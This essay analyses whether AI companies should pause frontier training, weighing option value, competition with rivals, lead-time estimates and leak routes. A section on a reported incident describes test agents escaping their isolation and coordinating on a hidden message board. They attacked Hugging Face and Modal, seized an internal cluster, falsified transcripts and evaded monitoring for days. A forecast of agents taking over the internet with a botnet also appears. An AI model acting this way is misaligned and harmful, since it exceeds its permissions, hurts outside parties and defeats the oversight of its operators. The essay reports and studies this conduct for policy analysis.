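The left side is the irreversible harm that the company could have avoided by pausing. The right side is the temporary loss from the pause plus the ground that the company never regains. With the numbers above and a temporary loss of 2, the pause is worthwhile if the company permanently loses less than about 7% of the project's value. Saying that a pause can be undone means saying that k is close to 0. If k is large, continuing is in some ways the more reversible choice, because a company that is still ahead can pause next month, but one that has fallen behind may no longer have a project worth pausing.

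Companies also have to choose how much to pause, since all of the pauses in 2026 were partial. Hanemann warns that some results about option value change when the choice is a matter of degree instead of all or nothing. The same evidence can justify a small slowdown but not a large one, so a good argument for pausing one training run does not necessarily justify pausing the whole research programme.

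Not every decision that a company makes in stages contains an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who in 2004 listed three conditions: the firm needs a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses and a real decision at the end. A company that pauses its own research usually has the right to resume, but whether its losses are limited depends on its rivals. A company can most easily fail the third condition. Managers may have promised investors that work will resume, or staff may treat the restart as a matter of scheduling, and then the pause delays the research without giving the company a real choice about whether to resume.

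### What the time has to teach

If a company learns nothing during a pause, the pause is worth 40 − c, which is less than not pausing. Amodei raises the same objection to the pauses proposed in 2023, which he thought made little sense at the time. The question then was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models could not yet act as coherent agents and were not capable of serious deception or hacking. He writes that trying to solve their alignment problems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

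His answer in 2026 is that the models now show the problems researchers need to study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on alignment. He is describing a coordinated slowdown, though, and a company that pauses alone for six weeks can expect to learn much less. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written by an Anthropic employee in a purely personal capacity, makes the same basic case that safety progress takes time and each stage of development has to leave enough time for it.

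Amodei describes a different kind of learning from the test in the worked example. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) separates the two kinds. Safety work can make a system less likely to cause a catastrophe, and it can also tell people how dangerous the system is. Only information about the danger creates option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense, but improving the system can justify a pause on its own. In the example, each percentage point cut from the probability of harm is worth 6. If the company learned nothing about the alarm but used the pause to cut the probability from 10% to 8%, the pause would be worth 52 − c, nearly as much as a pause with the test.

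Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a formula for this second benefit. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top experts at almost every mental task. The net benefit of a month's pause is

mA − w,

where A is the danger still ahead, m is roughly the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of running the existing model for another month. If research removes nothing, m is 0 and the pause only adds danger. The worked example leaves w out, which flatters the pause a little, since a company that stops training usually keeps its current models running.

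Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if this period goes ahead at full speed. Other estimates are much lower, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. With the 75% figure, A starts at 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause is worth 0.117, or about 8% of the danger ahead. If the company moves its research chips to safety work during the pause, the benefit rises to 0.255. If it gives all its chips to customers instead, safety knowledge grows at half the usual speed.

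The value of m is the weakest part of the calculation. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, and chooses m to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a system of outside risk assessment would lower the 75% to about 40%. The formula states well what a defender of pausing has to show, but it does not provide the evidence.

Companies may also learn more by continuing. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that people make complex systems safe through feedback, since they almost never get them right on the first try. In the worked example, suppose a company catches 70% of true alarms if it keeps working with the model, but only 50% if it pauses. Continuing while testing is then worth 55.5 and pausing is worth 56, so even a small loss from waiting would make pausing the worse choice. The argument is strongest for problems that appear only in use,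 like the behaviour that OpenAI's staff saw in its long-running model after earlier tests had missed it. It is weaker if the company can study the model in a secure environment during the pause, which a pause in training or in capability research allows.

The reason for a pause also affects what a company can learn from it. If the company is worried that a model hides its reasoning or breaks out of test environments, it can investigate while capability research is paused. If it is worried that automated research is accelerating, it cannot directly observe how fast that research would have gone. It could instead give some research teams the new model and others the old one, then compare their progress. This would slow research only partly, but it would give the company some evidence about the acceleration.

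Bostrom adds tests to his model of when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The decision-makers don't know how dangerous the system is, and they run a new test each time safety work has cut the danger by another fifth. Under the best plan, they launch early if the system does well on the tests and wait if it keeps failing, so the launch date isn't fixed in advance. But as Bostrom points out, the value of testing depends on whether the decision-makers are willing and able to respond to the results. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, has option value only if the company is prepared to extend it.

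### Early or late

A company that accepts all this could still decide to save its pause for later, when the danger is more obvious and there may be more to learn. In Gan's model, pausing early is mostly better. A month of safety research protects against more of the danger if it comes earlier, and the company loses less by standing still while its current model is weak. In the scenario, capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast, reaching the halfway mark after 15.1 months out of 18. At 15.9 months, about three and a half weeks later, a month's pause starts to add more danger than it removes if the company keeps its usual share of chips on safety. If research accelerates like this, a company that waits for unmistakable signs of danger will probably pause too late.

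In Gan's model, a company that pauses too early loses little. A later pause can work better because stronger models may make safety research more productive, and because what researchers learn from weak models may not carry over to strong ones. With neither effect, a 12-month pause at the start, with the research chips moved to safety work, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. If safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best start is at 9.2 months, but the chance of catastrophe is still 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. The model leaves out how rivals would respond, and its pauses last a year, many times longer than any that OpenAI or Anthropic has called.

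Bostrom, by contrast, argues that in many of his scenarios the best plan is to move quickly until the dangerous system exists, and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. He expects safety to improve fastest during that pause, because researchers would have the real system to study. He considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a delay could mean losing some whom superintelligence might have saved. On that basis he concludes that even a high risk of catastrophe can be acceptable, a position that Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerationist and abhorrent. Including future generations would make longer delays easier to justify, but Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work.

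The disagreement about when to pause is partly about what to pause. Bostrom assumes that people can still stop once the dangerous system exists, but a company worried about runaway research fears that by then the system will have helped build its successor or escaped control. If the company is right, the late pause Bostrom recommends may not be possible. Otherwise he has the better argument, because people may learn more from a few weeks with the real system than from months with its predecessors.

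Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it matters. This applies to companies as much as to governments. *AI pause the case for ASAP* predicts the opposite, that a first pause makes the next one easier. Which prediction is right probably depends on whether staff know beforehand what the company will test and what result would let it resume. If they do, they can see a clean result as the answer they were waiting for. Otherwise, the same result looks like proof that the company stopped for nothing.

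## The case that a pause gives up ground to rivals for good

In the worked example, an early pause is worthwhile only if the company permanently loses very little of the project's value. People who oppose a unilateral pause think the company would lose a lot, because its rivals would keep the progress they made during the pause even after its own work resumed.

If the company is also more careful than its rivals, the loss matters to everyone, because a company that falls behind has less say in how others build the technology. Amodei calls his version of this idea the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in it. Amodei thinks this still works for a company that isn't in front, but less powerfully. In its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic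 similarly argues that its continued development is good for society because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. Anthropic's essay on the US and China in 2028 extends the argument to countries, saying that democracies must lead in AI because leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley supposed that things go right about 80% of the time if the careful company builds powerful AI quickly, and only 60% of the time if anyone else in the race does. Under those rough numbers, stopping alone is a bad bet.

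We can use the same estimates to work out when a temporary pause is worthwhile. Suppose the careful company has an even chance of getting there first, and a six-week pause cuts that to 45%. The pause lowers the overall chance of success by 1 percentage point (5% of the 20-point difference). The company makes this up if the extra time raises its own chance of success from 80% to a bit over 82%. But if the pause cuts its chance of being first from 50% to 25%, it would have to raise its own chance of success to 100% to break even. People who accept the same 80% and 60% can therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about how much six weeks would change who arrives first.

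### How competition changes the value of waiting

In McDonald and Siegel's model, a firm with no rivals waits until a project is worth twice its cost. When the project is worth exactly what it costs, the right to build it later is worth 25 cents per dollar of that cost.

The 25 cents disappears if there is a second firm and only the first to build gets anything. If one firm plans to build when the project is worth 2 times its cost, the other can build at 1.99 and take everything. The first firm expects this, so it plans to build at 1.98, and the other answers with 1.97. The process stops only at 1, where building earns nothing. This happens even though the project is as uncertain as before and the firms could learn just as much by waiting.

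Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985) studied a less extreme race in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. In their model, two firms choose when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time, and the second adopter still earns something. Earlier work had assumed that firms commit to their dates in advance, and found that the first adopter earned more than the second. Fudenberg and Tirole let each firm watch the other and react. The first firm then has to adopt so early that it earns no more than the second.

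In the investment example, suppose the second firm can still build after the first, and the two then split the market equally. The second firm waits until the whole market is worth 4 times the cost, so that its half is worth 2 times the cost. If the first firm were sure of building first, it would wait until the market was worth 2 times the cost, and at break-even its right to build would be worth 12.5 cents. Because its rival could build first, it has to build at about 1.33 times the cost instead, and its right is worth 6.25 cents, the same as the second firm's.

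Competition can also reduce the value of waiting when nobody wins outright. Steven Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, looked at firms that add capacity bit by bit in a shared market. With n equal firms, each invests when new capacity is worth

nγ/(nγ − 1)

times its cost, where γ measures how strongly customers respond to price. If γ is 1.5, a monopolist waits until new capacity is worth 3 times its cost. With two firms the figure falls to 1.5, with five to about 1.15 and with ten to about 1.07. In a market with several strong AI companies, each would therefore have little private reason to wait even if none of them expected to win everything.

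Rivals don't always rush, though. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two firms competing for one patent whose value moves up and down. A firm pays a fixed cost to start research, then has some chance of making the discovery each year. Depending on these quantities, the firms either race or both wait longer than a single firm would, because each fears starting a patent race.

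The table shows both outcomes in a version of Weeds's model with a 2% discount rate, no trend in the patent's value and a 4% yearly chance of discovery for each firm that has started. The thresholds are multiples of the cost of research.

| How much the patent's value moves in a typical year | A firm without rivals starts when the patent is worth | With two rivals, research starts when the patent is worth |
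|---|---|---|
| 14% | 3 | 1.7 (one firm moves first) |
| 36% | 7.5 | 12.5 (both start together) |

In the second row, if one firm started while the patent was worth more than about 6.7, the other would follow immediately, so the first would gain no head start. Starting below that value would give it a head start, but one worth less than waiting together. Joint delay is therefore stable when a head start gains little and the outcome is very uncertain. It also depends on trust, since even in the second row a firm that expects its rival to start should start first.

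This gives AI companies some reason to pause together. If a rival can match a new model within a few months, a head start is worth less than in a winner-takes-all race. But if the first company to automate its research fully would stay ahead for good, the companies' situation looks like the first race, in which waiting is worth nothing. All of these models measure what waiting is worth to each firm, not to everyone together. Two firms that race to break-even both earn nothing, and both would gain from an agreement to wait. Amodei makes this point about AI when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without giving up their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

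Competition also reduces the harm that a company can prevent by pausing, because a rival that takes the same risk will cause some of that harm anyway. In the worked example, pausing beat carrying on and watching by at most 7.5. If a rival would cause half of the avoidable harm, that maximum falls to 3.75, and a permanent loss of about 4.6% of the project's value is enough to cancel it, compared with about 9% without the rival.

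### What six weeks cost

If two companies move at the same speed, a six-week delay shortens the leader's advantage by six weeks. A company that was three months ahead loses nearly half of its lead and has seven weeks left.

The effect on ability depends on how fast ability grows. Anthropic says the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, six weeks is about a third of a doubling, so at any given date after the restart, the paused company's models could complete tasks only about 79% as long as they otherwise would have. A model that would have managed 12-hour tasks would manage tasks of about nine and a half hours.

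With a constant doubling time this ratio never changes. If AI speeds up its own development, the gap can widen after the restart. Suppose ability A grows at a rate

g × A^θ,

where g is a constant and θ describes how ability affects the speed of research. If θ is 0, the doubling time is constant. The gap in ability widens if θ is greater than 0, meaning that more capable models make proportional progress faster. If θ is below 0, because new ideas get harder to find faster than the models improve at finding them, the gap shrinks.

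The table compares two companies that start out equally able, one of which pauses for six weeks. The first doubling takes about four months, and the figures show how many times more able the company that kept going is than the one that paused.

| Each doubling takes | At the restart | One year after the pause began | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.72 |
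| The same time | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 10% more time than the last | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.17 |

In all three cases the paused company is exactly six weeks behind, since it follows the same path six weeks late, but the amount of progress made in six weeks differs. The time gap grows only if something besides the company's own ability slows it down. For example, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment and other projects. If that slowed its capability research by 5% for a year, it would fall about two and a half weeks further behind.

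A pause could also slow a company by reducing its revenue. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argued in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that companies recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball was writing about delayed releases, but a research pause also delays the next release. If the competing model still arrives on schedule, a six-week delay would cut a three-month window nearly in half and leave less money for the next generation of chips. The company can keep selling its current models, so it would not lose all of that income.

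A widening gap is the best reason to expect a permanent loss, but it is a weaker argument against a pause over runaway research than it may seem. In the worked example, the company loses the value of the project only if it eventually resumes, which happens mostly when the alarm was false. If an alarm about runaway acceleration was false, θ is probably not far above 0 and the gap stays modest. If the alarm was true, the gap may widen quickly, but the rival is then running the dangerous process, which gives the company a strong reason to want the rival to stop too, rather than to resume its own research.

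### How far ahead the leaders are

Amodei estimates that US companies are a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Independent estimates mostly agree, although they measure different things.

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* for October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. OpenAI's best score had risen by a little under two points a month since April, when GPT-5.5 scored about 158. At that pace, Google's three-point deficit was equal to about seven weeks of progress. *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above October's joint leaders, or nearly three months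 of progress at the same pace.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further back, and many of the best come from China. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. For hacking skills alone, Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months, and the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

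*How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

Most of these figures also measure how long rivals took to match past scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the same index, against 51 for GLM-5.2. A company deciding whether to pause needs to know how long a rival will take to reach its present score, which could be much longer than 3.4 months.

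Reports on China also seem to contradict each other. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. But in late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

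Part of the difference comes from comparing a gap in scores with a gap in time. Epoch AI describes its 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the faster pace of the following summer, 8 points took between four and five months. When the leaders speed up, a follower that stays 8 points behind appears to be fewer months behind, even though the gap in ability hasn't changed.

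### Whether rivals gained during the 2026 pauses

Google is the most obvious candidate for a rival that gained ground. It released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, a day before OpenAI ended its second halt, and to the public on October 13. The release brought Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Its best recent score rose from 157 to 166 in about six weeks, though the 157 belonged to Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its smaller and cheaper line. Google had presumably been preparing Argon since long before the August pause, because a company can't build a model like that in the few weeks that OpenAI was paused. Mantell and Stewart do not connect Argon's release to OpenAI's halt.

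The evidence of a gain on OpenAI is stronger for Anthropic, whose Fable 5.2 passed Astra by five points in November. OpenAI's two interruptions to reinforcement learning lasted 20 to 25 days in total. At a little under two points a month, they explain at most one and a half of those five points. The long hold on OpenAI's largest run might explain more, but Anthropic's own score also rose quickly.

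The Chinese gains began before either pause. Bloomberg Intelligence recorded the gap narrowing from May to June, and OpenAI first slowed down in July. The gap may have narrowed further by October, but there is no sign that the pauses sped this up. Anthropic's delay began only in November, so any effect on its next model won't be visible until well into 2027.

A small effect would be hard to see, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 runs from about 155 to 166 and six weeks of progress adds only about two and a half points. The record is therefore compatible with a loss of several weeks. But it does not support the idea that a pause of that length removes a company from the leading group, since OpenAI shared the top score three weeks after its second halt.

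### Spending the lead now or later

A company that wants to stay in front can slow down only by as much as its lead. If it is 13 weeks ahead and uses six of them now, it has only seven left for when its models are more powerful. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for saving that time for late in an intelligence explosion. It says the risk of moving too fast is higher then, and each week is worth more because smarter models can help with alignment and governance. It criticises a fixed cap on research computing because such a cap would add most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak.

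A company's lead also allows a much shorter pause than some people want. Bostrom recommends a late pause of months or a few years, and the pauses in Gan's model last a year. A three-month lead is too short to cover either, whether the company pauses early or late. Pauses of that length require rivals to slow down too.

Saving a lead for later makes sense only if it will still be there. A rival can erase it by stealing the weights, and the AI Futures Project accepts that it may be better to spend more time at low levels of capability when protection against theft and distillation is weak. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each month of catching up by copying. The lead then has about a 54% chance of surviving a year, so a week saved for next year has to be worth at least 1.85 times as much as a week used today.

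A company can also lose its lead through ordinary competition. Google was close to the front in February, but in August Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that it had somehow fallen behind again. In October it was close once more, and in November Anthropic moved ahead of everyone. A company that saves its lead for the right moment may no longer have one when that moment comes.

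The case for using lead time early is strongest when the time goes to work that protects the rest of the lead. For example, if Anthropic's work on securing its weights keeps its lead from being stolen, that may make up for some of the six weeks. There is more reason to save time that would go to a general slowdown, because researchers can do the same general safety work later with stronger models.

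The hardest problem with saving a lead is that a company can always find a reason to keep saving it, because at every stage it can expect its next models to be more dangerous, and more useful for safety research, than its current ones. Its managers will also find the lead harder to give up as it becomes more valuable. A company that says it is saving its lead should therefore write down in advance under what conditions it would use the lead, and how much of it.

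### How a company can get the ground back

A company loses less ground by pausing if its rivals pause too. Siegler compared August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when everyone slows down and nobody may overtake, although the AI companies had no formal agreement. Siegler also listed less flattering explanations, including that the companies wanted to cut spending before going public or had run out of computing power. OpenAI's pause of 20 to 25 days offset part of Anthropic's six weeks, so Anthropic's net loss against OpenAI was about two and a half to three weeks. This figure is rough because the two companies stopped different kinds of work. OpenAI's pause also doesn't help Anthropic against Google or the Chinese developers.

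A US company that pauses keeps its data centres, so it can use its advantage in computing power to catch up with Chinese rivals when it restarts. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage in AI computing at about 9 to 1 and argues that it matters more than a lead of a few months in research. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio closer to 7 to 1. Research speed increases less than proportionally with computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On that estimate, it would make up six lost weeks in just under seven weeks.

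If US companies really moved 1.9 times as fast, their lead should have grown by many months over the past year, but Bloomberg Intelligence found that it shrank through June. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers got some of their progress from American models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate homegrown Chinese capability from the part that depends on the US through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. They argue that the useful question is how large the gap would be if the US slowed down.

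A pause gives up less ground to a rival that copies the leader. If 40% of a rival's progress came from copying the leader, and the leader stopped for six weeks, the rival would gain about 3.6 weeks instead of six. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about a slowdown of all US companies, which would leave Chinese developers with weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. A company that paused alone would get much less of this benefit, because rivals could still copy from other US companies.

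Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that current safety proposals would cost the US perhaps 1% to 2%, against a tenfold advantage in computing power. That is a good answer to the claim that safety testing will hand the race to China, but it has little bearing on a company that stops training for weeks. The essay also notes that most people who want a full pause want it to be mutual.

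Chips give a paused company much less protection against another American company, because the leaders' resources are far more alike. The paused company can hope that its rivals will have setbacks of their own. Parrack writes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and suggests that a steadier pace might be faster overall. To make up for the lost time this way, a six-week pause has to prevent an average of six weeks of later delays, for example by cutting the chance of a 12-week setback from 75% to 25%, which is a lot to expect from one pause. A smaller reduction would still recover part of the time.

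Google's return in October is the clearest evidence that a company can recover its position, at least for now. Within eight months, it fell from near the front to clearly behind, then recovered most of the lost ground. But Google is unusually rich, and people still did a large share of the research when it recovered. If models come to do nearly all of the research and θ is well above 0, a company in the same position might be unable to recover.

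The claim that a company loses influence by pausing is the easiest part of the argument to answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei admits a company can race to the top from second place. Mowshowitz adds that by racing for the lead, Anthropic pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead also accelerates the field. A pause might add to Anthropic's influence, because recruits could mention it to the companies they turned down.

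A lead makes a company safer only if the company is willing to use it to slow down. Otherwise it brings only revenue and influence. Mowshowitz only partly accepts Amodei's account of Anthropic's past sacrifices, and thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. The six-week delay is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to slow down than either man's view, provided that the company really had planned to start in November.

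## The case that carrying on is the step that cannot be undone

On one view, carrying on can't be undone, because each month of automated research leaves behind models, methods and code that a later pause won't remove. A company can stop making more of them, but it can't recall what has already left its control. Companies that worry about their rivals tend to treat carrying on as the flexible choice, because a company that is still ahead can pause next month. But the amount at stake each month is growing. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

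### Stolen weights

Theft of a model's weights is the clearest example. The company can't switch off a stolen model, monitor its use or stop the thief from removing its safeguards.

The weights of a large model take time to copy. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of these learned numbers, according to the think tank CEPA. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, and copying them over a connection capped at 100 megabits a second takes about two and a half days. A company can therefore slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave its secure systems, but this helps only if somebody notices the copying before it finishes.

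AI companies behave as if the threat is serious. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from US intelligence to counter spying by foreign states. In the article, the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company, says spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. The hires are weak evidence of how often spies succeed. Public cases are also a poor guide to the risk, because a company may not know that someone has copied its weights, and has reasons to keep quiet if it does.

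### The Hugging Face incident

A model can also cause harm outside the company without anyone stealing it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke, uninstructed, into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

The test measured hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof, but many agents were mistakenly given tasks with no solution. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), co-written by a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents got around this and set up a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on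 July 11. METR concluded that the attackers were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI's software scored the test. They had guessed wrong about the scoring, so the attack did not improve their results.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had also reached a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had taken over an application run by one of Modal's customers. From July 13 the agents turned to OpenAI's own networks, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster.

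OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. The attack wound down after July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR could not establish. On July 19, 11 days after the agents had set up the message board, an alert from OpenAI's monitoring uncovered their activity. Copying Kimi K3 over the slow connection above would take less than a quarter of that time. OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they reached Hugging Face's systems.

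Hugging Face could repair much of the damage. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, reports that Hugging Face had closed the way in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. The company found no sign that the attacker had altered its public models or the software it distributes. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and told the maker of one program about a vulnerability the agents had found in it.

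Some of the agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. This could not be undone, because anyone who downloaded the data while it was public could keep it. Such data is useful only as long as developers can't train on it, so even a brief exposure can spoil it.

Nobody can fully reconstruct what happened either. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the logs showed no bulk copying, but that this doesn't prove nothing got out. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and that its data missed a small fraction of the activity. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their inquiry did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

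The timeline gives some support to pausing on ambiguous signs, though a pause is worth little if the company restarts before it understands why it had to stop. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent posting messages and reaching the internet. If OpenAI had stopped that work until it understood what the team had seen, it would probably have prevented any harm to outsiders. OpenAI did interrupt the tests in early July, when heavy agent activity crashed the service the agents were using to communicate. Staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which inadvertently erased the agents' messages. But the people in charge did not know about the message board, so they restarted the tests, and within days the agents had set up another one.

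In September, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast describes a different kind of harm, because OpenAI could end its own agents' activity by stopping their runs, but a model that had copied itself onto other people's computers would keep running.

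### Methods that staff take with them

A research finding leaks more easily than weights do, because a researcher can explain a useful method in one conversation. People change jobs, publish papers and talk to friends at other companies. A product can also partly reveal a method, since rivals who see that something works know it is worth looking for. Agents also record their methods in code and logs, which a thief can copy.

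In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI employee over a hidden recording device. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the employee is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The charge is an allegation and doesn't establish that any finding reached a rival. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls limit what a new recruit can carry away, but experienced researchers would still remember the methods they have learned.

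It is hard to measure how long a finding stays secret, because neither the company that keeps it nor a rival that copies it has a reason to say so. The speed at which rivals catch up gives a rough limit. If open-weight models match the scores of the best closed models after about four months on average, their developers have by then either learned the methods behind those scores or found substitutes. A company may be able to keep a method secret much longer if it uses the method only in models that outsiders never see.

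A rival also needs chips to use a method, and Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing frontier models. Some findings ought to spread. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends partly on other companies adopting the safety methods Anthropic publishes.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can distil a model through an ordinary customer account. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, possibly with their government's knowledge. The accusation, reported in IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026), does not prove how much the companies gained. CEPA argues that, in Moonshot's case, Washington recast a technical achievement as theft. It notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was reportedly the first open model to beat its closed rivals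 on a major coding benchmark. Copying those rivals may have helped, but it would not easily explain that result by itself.

Distillation by outsiders does not directly support the claim that carrying on with research is irreversible. Outsiders can distil a model only once they can use it, so the risk comes from releasing the model. In August, Anthropic had a model it called "Model 2" that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily. A company that fears distillation can therefore delay its releases and keep its research going. Anthropic has also delayed releases for another reason. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve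 the classifiers that detect misuse.

### Code that nobody has read

Carrying on also changes the company. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 and another model, Mythos 5, for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data. A flaw in one model may pass to later models trained on data it generated, even after the company has retired the original.

People also lose track of the code. A typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024. Suppose people read all of the code in 2024 and still read at the same pace. They would now read an eighth of it, and each month of work would leave a backlog that takes seven months to clear. If they did nothing but read during a six-week pause, and this let them read four times as fast, they would get through three weeks' worth of code at the current rate.

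AI reviewers can take over much of the reading, but a company worried that its models hide things needs some other check on what they wrote. A model's role is also easier to limit before staff have organised their work around it. Amodei says that Anthropic held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

Still, this is the weakest of the five routes as an argument about irreversibility, because the company has the code and can pay people to read it, rewrite it or throw it away. That may be slow and expensive, but it doesn't require anyone else's cooperation.

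### What a pause can still prevent

A pause in training the next model does little about leaks from models and methods that already exist. Protecting those takes other measures:

| What gets out or builds up | What a company prevents by not training the next model | What protects against existing models and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | New weights for a thief to copy | Stricter access and slower outgoing connections |
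| Attacks by the company's agents | Attacks by more capable agents | Closed test environments, monitoring, stopping the runs |
| Methods | New findings, but only if smaller experiments also stop | Very little, once staff know them |
| Answers that rivals distil | Copying from a better model | Blocking suspicious accounts or withdrawing the product |
| Code that nobody has read | Little, if agents go on writing code | Reading or replacing it |

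Anthropic's delay shows the limits in the third row. Rojas notes that the company has not paused its smaller-scale internal research. Amodei expects that work to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Its researchers are therefore still producing findings that could leak.

The timing of a pause therefore matters, because there are no weights to steal until a company trains the model. Once the weights exist, pausing further research leaves them as easy to steal as before. Even a pause that starts before training only postpones the risk if the company later trains the same model behind the same defences. To prevent a leak for good, the company has to improve its security during the pause or learn something that persuades it not to build the model.

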